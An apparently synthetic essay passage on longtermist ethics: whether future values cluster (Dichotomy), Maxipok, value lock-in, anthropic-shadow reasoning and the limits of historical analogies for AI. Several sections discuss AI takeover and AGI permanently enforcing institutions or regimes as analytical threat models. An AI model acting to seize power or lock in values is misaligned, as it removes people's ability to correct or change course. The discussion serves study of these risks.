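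But the same reasoning applies to any desire that does not fade with wealth. Some people might want to live as long as possible, or collect star systems as a hobby. Others might build endless temples to their god. Many people could also compete to be the richest, and that competition has no natural limit. Wealth could therefore lead people to devote almost everything to a single purpose, and that purpose might not be good.

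### An upper limit on value

If value has an upper limit, large and happy futures could all be almost equally good. Forethought illustrates this with functions that rise steeply and then level off, such as tanh. Suppose the value of a future is tanh(W), where W is total wellbeing in suitable units. A future with W = 0.1 is worth about 0.10, one with W = 3 is worth 0.995, and one with W = 3 million is worth almost exactly 1. Most futures other than extinction would then be close to the maximum value.

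Common intuitions give this idea some support. Forethought imagines a utopia of a hundred billion happy, free people, with little suffering and no war. Few people would trade it for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better.

However, Dichotomy follows only if the limit falls within a narrow range. If the limit is too high, surviving futures will be spread along the curve below it. If it is too low, the world is already close to the maximum, and the long-term future matters little.

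The limit may also apply to the whole universe. If other civilisations already contribute most of W, humanity changes the total only slightly, and the curve is almost straight over such a small change. Doubling humanity's wellbeing would then nearly double the value it adds, so the values of surviving futures would spread out again.

Suffering creates another problem, because a limit on goodness does not imply a limit on badness. If a hell ten times as large is about ten times as bad, the worst futures have values far below zero and need not form a cluster. Humanity could in principle reach about 10²² star systems. If a good future in just one solar system is close to the maximum good, even a tiny chance of filling all those systems with suffering could outweigh every good future. Under this view, extinction could be preferable to survival, whereas following Maxipok means trying to prevent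 extinction.

### When only the best use of resources counts

Another argument for Dichotomy is that the best use of resources produces far more value than almost any other likely use. Forethought calls this hypothetical best product "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium is whatever yields the most pleasure per unit of energy. If valorium is thousands of times better than everything else, a civilisation either makes it or achieves almost nothing by comparison.

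The relevant comparison is between the best use of resources and the uses that people are likely to choose. Most possible uses are worthless, but people may still reliably choose valuable ones, just as car makers reliably produce cars even though almost every arrangement of metal fails to be a car.

Evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. In informal polls, Forethought found that people generally would not accept a 50% chance of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences.

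All this evidence comes from human minds, which did not evolve to be as happy as possible. Other minds might have much better experiences, so Forethought leaves the question open.

Whether futures appear to form two clusters also depends on the scale used to compare them. Suppose five futures are worth 1, 100, 10,000, 1 million and 100 million. Measured as a share of the best, the first four lie between 0 and 1%, so they look like a single cluster near zero. On a scale where each hundredfold increase counts as one step, all five are evenly spaced. MacAskill accepts that a future could be wonderful compared with the present and still fall far short of the best. People living in such futures would notice differences that are negligible under this kind of Dichotomy.

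### Divided resources and uncertain theories

One of Forethought's two objections to all three defences is that groups with different values may share the available resources. If valorium is a thousand times better than anything else, the future is worth about 30% of the best possible one when the groups that want valorium control 30% of space, and about 60% when they control 60%. The same applies if individuals split their own resources between moral causes and other uses. Sharing matters less if value has an upper limit, but groups that create suffering could still produce a wide range of bad outcomes.

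With many groups, outcomes could again fall into something close to two clusters. Suppose all groups are the same size and each has an independent 10% chance of wanting valorium. The share of resources devoted to valorium typically differs from 10% by about 9 percentage points with ten groups, but by only 0.3 points with 10,000. Nearly every future without extinction would then be worth about 10% of the best one, and avoiding extinction would matter much more than chance differences between groups.

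But independence is unlikely if most groups inherit their values from a few founding societies. People could also change those values before the groups spread out. Raising the chance from 10% to 20% would double the value of the surviving futures, whereas under Dichotomy no action can move the clusters.

Forethought's other objection is that nobody knows whether societies converge on the good, whether value has a limit, or how much better valorium would be. Suppose we give Dichotomy a 50% chance of being true and think that, if it is false, the value of the future is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. There is then a 40% chance that the value lies between 10 and 90, so the distribution is not strongly bimodal. We would need to be about 90% sure of Dichotomy to bring that chance down to 8%.

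The calculation assumes that the best future is equally valuable under both theories, which is doubtful. If it is worth 1,000 under the theory that supports Dichotomy but only 10 under the other, every future under the second theory is worth 1% or less on the shared scale, and the two clusters reappear.

Forethought replies that this way of comparing theories gives too much weight to the most extreme ones. If a theory on which valorium is a thousand times better outweighs more modest theories, then a theory on which it is a hundred thousand times better could outweigh the first, unless the second is about a hundred times less likely. Still more extreme theories could follow without end. This is a good reason to distrust the comparison, but there is no agreed alternative.

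### Whether values and power could be locked in

Maxipok could be right even if Dichotomy is false, provided existential catastrophes were the only events with permanent effects. The effects of dictatorships, wars and changes in moral values would then eventually fade. Forethought points out that this argument would justify preventing only the end of human-originating civilisation. It would not justify work on AI alignment, because AIs that killed everyone would continue that civilisation.

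Forethought also thinks that values, institutions or the distribution of power are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. Railways could switch from an old gauge when a government or cartel arranged the change, but artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can, might enforce a constitution against everyone who wanted to change it. It could store copies of itself in many places and compare them to check that its goals had not drifted.

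Space settlement could have a similar effect, because the distances between stars might make defence so much easier than attack that groups could keep whatever territory they claimed first. Even a temporary dictatorship could matter, since a dictator who held power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then acquire AGI before those ran out.

These mechanisms are untested. Exact copies preserve an AI's instructions, but the AI would have to interpret them in new situations, and its interpretation could change as it learned. Nobody knows whether defence would be easier than attack between stars.

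Beckstead gives more familiar examples of chance events with lasting effects, including the rise of Christianity and the creation of the US Constitution, whose own rules make it hard to change. Both Christianity and the Constitution have lasted for centuries without AGI, but they don't show that an institution could last for millions of years.

Forethought suggests limiting premature commitments, for example by temporarily banning claims to territory in space or requiring governments to renew major treaties at regular intervals. This advice does not depend on being sure that lock-in will happen, but the limits would be less valuable if future generations could easily reverse bad decisions.

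### Replies from defenders

In his 2013 reply to Beckstead, Bostrom already accepts part of the case against a strict Dichotomy. He writes that global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously and affect the long-term outcome accordingly. But he points out that becoming permanently stuck in a radically poor state counts as an existential catastrophe, so Maxipok covers the worst kinds of lock-in. A broader principle, such as "do what is best", would be more likely to be correct but would give little guidance.

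The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, objects that a rule of thumb can be useful without always being right. He argues that people should compare Maxipok with other rules, and that a few failures would not show that another rule works better. He also finds a weaker version of Dichotomy more plausible, on which most lock-ins that predictably move humanity away from the best futures would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could have had. Such lock-ins would themselves count as existential catastrophes.

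The weaker version could change the advice in the world-government example. Suppose the 5% loss represents a 5% chance that authoritarian rule makes the future worthless and a 95% chance that it does no lasting harm. The expected value is still 95, but the world government raises existential risk from 1% to 5%, so Maxipok correctly rules it out. The original objection works only if the loss is moderate and nearly certain.

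A defender of the two-kinds view can also argue that the values of possible futures may differ by so many orders of magnitude that a civilisation must deliberately aim at the best future to achieve even 1% of its value. Few futures would then have between 1% and 99% of that value, provided the whole civilisation had the same aim. If only a tenth of it aimed at the best future, the result would have about 10% of that value.

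*Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes* (March 2025) describes the problem as roughly a race to have a good process of reflection guide the future before a bad one does. Such a race could produce two very different outcomes if the winner controlled everything, or many if several processes shared control.

Maxipok also has a practical advantage that doesn't depend on Dichotomy. Rival governments can agree to prevent human extinction even if they disagree about what a good future would look like. They would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent, and if one of them tried to decide alone, it could start a conflict.

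## What the historical record can and cannot show about AI

People who disagree about AI often cite the same few historical cases. Home insurance is the easiest place to see what makes such evidence useful, because the necessary conditions mostly hold there. An insurer can predict fairly well how many houses will burn down next year. Next year's fires will start in stoves and wiring, as last year's did, and in houses of about the same size. The insurer has records of many thousands of houses, and a fire in one town rarely spreads to another. A house that burns to the ground stays in the records because its owner makes a claim.

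An inference from past collapses or technologies to AI needs a shared mechanism, a comparable scale, enough independent cases, and no filter that hides some of the results. How strictly it needs them depends on the claim, because one good case can show that an outcome is possible but not that it is likely.

### Local collapses and a connected world

Bostrom points out that every past collapse was local, so other societies could continue the work of those that failed. The people who left Mesa Verde, for example, could join communities to the south. When much of western Europe lost its towns and schools, Constantinople still had Roman law, and western scholars were studying Justinian's law code again by about 1100. Bostrom thinks that nuclear war, global environmental change or the growing interdependence of countries could remove this protection.

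A record of local collapses is weak evidence about that danger. Suppose the world has ten regions, each with a 10% chance of collapsing in any century. If they collapse independently, the chance that all ten do so in the same century is one in ten billion. If there is also a 1% chance per century of a shock that brings down every region at once, the risk of global collapse is about a hundred million times higher. Yet there is still about a 60% chance that fifty centuries would pass without such a shock, and the historical record would then probably show nothing unusual.

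Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, argues in an essay for Aeon that past collapses were often slow and mild. In his account, the Maya decline took three centuries and raised mortality by 10–15%, while some areas flourished. After Egypt's Old Kingdom fell, ordinary people's tombs became richer and more common. A governor named Ankhtifi claimed that starving people had eaten their children, but he had reason to exaggerate a crisis he took credit for handling.

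Kemp expects a modern collapse to be much worse than past ones. People now depend on the state's infrastructure, few know how to live off the land, and failures can spread quickly through connected systems. Weapons are also far more destructive. When the Soviet Union fell, it had 39,000 nuclear weapons and 1.5 million kilograms of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and its successors did not keep control of all of it. Kemp argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that many people lived better after an empire fell because they could go back to farming or herding without paying tribute, which few people could do today.

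Some of Kemp's evidence does not fully support his argument. To show how much people depend on infrastructure, he cites the New York blackout of July 1977, when police arrested 4,500 looters and 550 officers were injured. But New Yorkers were largely peaceful during the blackouts of 1965 and 2003, and Kemp himself partly blames the economic troubles of the 1970s. The Soviet collapse is a better test, with mixed results. Life expectancy in Russia fell by about five years between 1990 and 1994, a huge loss for a country at peace. But most basic services continued, and nobody detonated a stray nuclear warhead.

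Others expect people to recover even from a global collapse. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that humanity would survive but could never recover from. William MacAskill takes a similar view in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), though he worries that survivors might lack easily mined coal. Survivors would have domesticated crops, books and the metal in ruined cities, none of which the first farmers had. But the fast recoveries of West Germany and Japan after 1945 are poor evidence for this view, because both had help from the United States, whose cities the war had barely damaged.

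Much of this disagreement is about time. Kemp doubts that survivors could rebuild, while Bostrom asks whether anyone would ever do so. People took roughly ten thousand years to go from the first farms to the first factories. If survivors took as long, hundreds of generations would live with the consequences, but Bostrom could still count it as a recovery.

Using past recoveries to predict future ones also assumes that the cause of the disaster goes away. Droughts and epidemics ended, so survivors could start again. People who had lost control to AI systems might still face those systems whenever they tried to rebuild.

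### How much 168 crises can rule out

None of the 168 crises in the Crisis Database ended in human extinction. As a rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in n independent trials, its probability per trial is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 168 crises, the limit is 3/168, or about 1.8%. If the true risk were that high, the chance of getting through all 168 without an extinction would be only about 5%.

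Even taken at face value, this limit is not very reassuring, since a 1.8% risk per crisis adds up to about 17% over ten crises. It also assumes that every crisis could have ended in extinction. If only some of them could, the others are not trials at all, and the limit rises quickly:

| Crises that could have caused extinction | Highest risk per crisis consistent with a clean record |
|---|---|
| 168 | 1.8% |
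| 50 | 5.8% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 0 | No limit |

The last row is probably the right one, because no ruler in the database had the means to kill everyone on Earth. The Inka succession dispute could not have killed anyone in Europe, and before 1492 even an epidemic was very unlikely to cross the Atlantic.

The rule also requires the old trials to resemble the new one. Someone who has driven a car 168 times without crashing has learned very little about whether they could land a plane. The crises were not fully independent either, since several states suffered from the same cold climate in the seventeenth century. If crises came in groups of four that always shared an outcome, the 168 would amount to only 42 cases, and the limit would be about 7% even if every crisis could have caused extinction.

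Human survival is much better evidence about older dangers. Asteroids and supervolcanoes have threatened people every year for about 200,000 years, so the same rule limits the natural risk of extinction to about 3 in 200,000 a year, or 0.15% a century. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) describes a more careful calculation by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall in 2019. They found that humanity's survival so far is about a million times more likely if the yearly risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000. But advanced AI did not exist in any of those years, so these calculations set no limit on the risk from it.

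### Histories that nobody could observe

Nobody can look back on a past in which humanity died out. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this leads people to underestimate the risk of rare catastrophes. Similarly, an insurer would badly underestimate the risk of fire if burned houses disappeared from its files.

Their example is an eruption like that of Toba, in Sumatra, 74,000 years ago. Toba may have reduced humanity to about a thousand people, although later archaeological finds have cast doubt on this. Suppose such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and people have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have no eruption, and people survive on 50 of the other 500. That leaves 550 planets with people, of which one in eleven has had an eruption. If the people on these planets estimate the risk from how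 often inhabited planets have had an eruption, they will put it at about 9% instead of 50%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5.

If P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance of surviving it, the general formula for this factor is:

(1 − P + PQ) / Q

The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical estimates deserve no confidence when an event would certainly kill everyone.

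They see a possible sign of the effect in the dates and sizes of impact craters. Geologists will never find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit Earth within the last million years, because such an impact would have left no one to find it. The filter can also hide histories with milder catastrophes. Ćirković (2007) points out in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* that humans might not exist if the asteroid that struck 65 million years ago had been larger or smaller.

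Evidence from elsewhere can reduce the problem, because the existence of human observers does not depend on what happened there. For example, astronomers can count asteroids directly and estimate how often stars explode by observing other galaxies.

### The case against the anthropic shadow

*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* (2023) argues against a popular version of the argument, which holds that because only people in surviving worlds can discuss the Cold War, surviving it without a nuclear war is not evidence of anything.

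Thomas objects that evidence can be informative even if nobody could have had different evidence. He compares the anthropic shadow with fishing. Someone who uses a net with six-inch holes will catch only big fish and learn nothing about small ones, because the size of the holes normally doesn't depend on how many small fish are in the pond. But the survival of life does depend on how often deadly eruptions occur, so the fact that anyone is alive is evidence that they are rare.

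Thomas also imagines a Martian who has studied Earth's geology and would have existed whatever happened on Earth. Unlike a human, the Martian could have discovered that life on Earth had ended. But both know the same facts about Earth's eruptions, and Thomas sees no reason for them to disagree about how often eruptions happen.

A numerical example shows the error in the factor of 5.5. Suppose the geological record covers 22 periods and contains two eruptions, and that life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. We can then compare the hypothesis that the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 with the hypothesis that it is 1 in 11.

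| Evidence | Hypothesis it favours | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 22 periods | 1 in 11 | 79,000 to 1 |
| Given survival, there were only two eruptions | 1 in 2 | 15 to 1 |
| Both together | 1 in 11 | 5,200 to 1 |

Survivors should expect to find unusually few eruptions in their past, which alone would suggest that the true rate is higher than the observed rate. But their survival is much stronger evidence that the rate is low. Taken together, these two effects give the same result as for a coin that lands heads twice in 22 flips. The observed rate is therefore a reasonable estimate, and it becomes more reliable as the record gets longer.

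Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) had made much the same case with a game of Russian roulette. A player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player who keeps the same gun for the second round has about a 50% chance of surviving both, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for a player who switches. If the player learned nothing from surviving the first round, switching would make no difference. One commenter defended the anthropic shadow on the grounds that people only see the records of surviving worlds, but later withdrew the defence.

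Thomas's paper has changed the minds of several people who used to accept the anthropic shadow. Rose (2024), who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum, was more than 80% confident of eventually agreeing with it entirely. In the comments, Trammell supposed that the yearly risk of extinction was either 50% or 10%, with both equally likely at the start. After one year of survival, the probability of the higher risk falls to 36% under both standard theories of how to reason from one's own existence, whereas a full anthropic shadow would leave it at 50%.

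Lukas Finnveden replied that one of those theories gives 38.5% if there are two inhabited planets instead of one. Trammell traced the difference to a separate puzzle, the doomsday argument, according to which people should expect to live in a world with relatively few observers. Finnveden found this convincing.

Crisford shows that the anthropic shadow can still return if there are very many inhabited planets and people treat themselves as a random draw only from observers at the same point in their planet's history. This is an unusual assumption, though the writer Scott Alexander suggested that it might be no stranger than others in the field. Nobody in the discussion could name anyone who had argued for it, and it is unclear what "the same point" would mean for an alien civilisation. Thomas's argument is the stronger one so far, although philosophers still disagree about the principles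 behind it.

If he is right, the Cold War does provide some evidence. Suppose its chance of ending in human extinction was either 99% or 20%, and both seemed equally likely beforehand. Humanity's survival reduces the probability that the 99% figure was correct from 50% to about 1%. But it barely helps distinguish a 20% risk from a 1% risk, because people would probably have survived either.

The outcome of this dispute matters little for AI. Ćirković and colleagues themselves say that deep history generally reveals little about dangers that people create. Even an unbiased record of the time before AI would contain no tests of AI. Ordinary selection effects distort comparisons between AI and the past more. Minor crises leave few records, failed conquistadors are less famous than Cortés, and researchers searched for technologies that had made sudden jumps.

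### What is new about AI and what is not

A company can train an AI system once and run as many copies as its computers can handle, whereas a state that wanted a thousand more officials had to wait for children to grow up and then teach each one. This weakens some lessons from the history of standards. If a new keyboard layout takes 100 hours to learn, an office of 1,000 typists must spend 100,000 hours learning it, but a company could update one AI system and replace every copy. The copies would also share any hidden flaw, so they could all fail at once.

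Earlier inventions sped up communication much more than they sped up thought. The telegraph cut the time a message took to cross the Atlantic from days to minutes, but the people at each end still needed time to decide what to do. AI systems could both send the messages and make the decisions. Societies that held out against better-armed outsiders often had decades to adapt, but people may not have as long to adapt to AI.

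Rulers have often depended on armed servants who had their own goals. The Mamluks were slave soldiers before they seized power in Egypt in 1250, and generals controlled most of the last western Roman emperors. These cases are good evidence that people can lose power to those who enforce it for them. But the Mamluks still needed peasants to grow their food, whereas AI systems that could run farms and factories might not need people.

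The power to make institutions permanent would also be new. Forethought lists several arrangements that could become fixed once AGI exists, including a world government and the legal rights of digital beings. Every regime in the historical record relied on people who died, and their successors had to be persuaded or forced to carry on. Past rulers' failure to make their regimes permanent is therefore weak evidence about whether AI systems could maintain one permanently.

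Other features of AI have better precedents. New technologies have usually spread unevenly, and the inventor has not always gained the most. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the countries that benefited most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread broadly useful technologies throughout their economies. Rivalry has also influenced who acquired earlier technologies. It contributed to the Soviet decision to build an atomic bomb and helped Ethiopia buy modern rifles. Institutions also affect how quickly people can use an invention. The railways of the American South could change their gauge in two days partly because an existing cartel organised the work.

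In these precedents, people ran the firms, armies and governments, so they probably fit the early years of AI best. If AI systems took over more of those roles, delays caused by training staff or persuading officials could shrink, and the precedents would become less reliable.

### How people use analogies for AI

Political scientists studied the misuse of historical analogies long before the current debate about AI. In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong examined how American officials decided to escalate the Vietnam War in 1965. He found that they compared it with the Korean War and with the appeasement of Hitler at Munich, often based on superficial similarities, and kept using these comparisons even after colleagues pointed out important differences.

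Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in *AI is Like…* (2023), a review of how metaphors affect policy. The choice of analogy can make one policy response seem natural before anyone has argued for it. Someone who thinks of AI as a weapon may look to arms control, while someone who thinks of it as a consumer product may look to safety standards and lawsuits.

A more careful approach is to study one case for the problems it reveals. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) does this with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. One failed negotiation can show what obstacles a similar agreement on AI might meet, such as mistrust over inspections, but not how likely that agreement is to fail.

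A single case can also support opposite conclusions. With nuclear weapons, someone who expects sudden change can point to the energy of the first atomic bombs, while someone who expects gradual change can point to the decades it took to build large arsenals. Optimists can cite the absence of nuclear war since 1945, and pessimists the close calls. Writers can guard against this by recording what they expect a case to show before they study it, as Daniel Kokotajlo did with the conquest of Mexico. They should also look for cases that share the feature they care about but turned out differently.

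### Inferences that survive and inferences that fail

These inferences survive the tests, mostly because they claim only that something can happen:

- A group that starts with far less power than its opponents can still take control of a large society, especially if it finds allies there.
- A large technical jump does not by itself determine what people do with the technology.
- A standard can last long after most users would prefer another, if many of them would have to switch together.

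These inferences fail:

- No past crisis killed everyone, so AI will not. The past crises could not have killed everyone.
- Societies recovered from earlier collapses, so the world would recover from a global one. Earlier survivors usually had neighbours, and the cause of their collapse usually went away.
- Every past regime ended, so one maintained by AI would end too. Every past regime depended on mortal people.
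- Cortés and Pizarro succeeded, so an AI takeover is likely. Two related successes cannot establish a probability.
- Most past outcomes were intermediate, so Dichotomy is false. Those outcomes were local and mostly temporary, whereas Dichotomy concerns the whole value of humanity's future.
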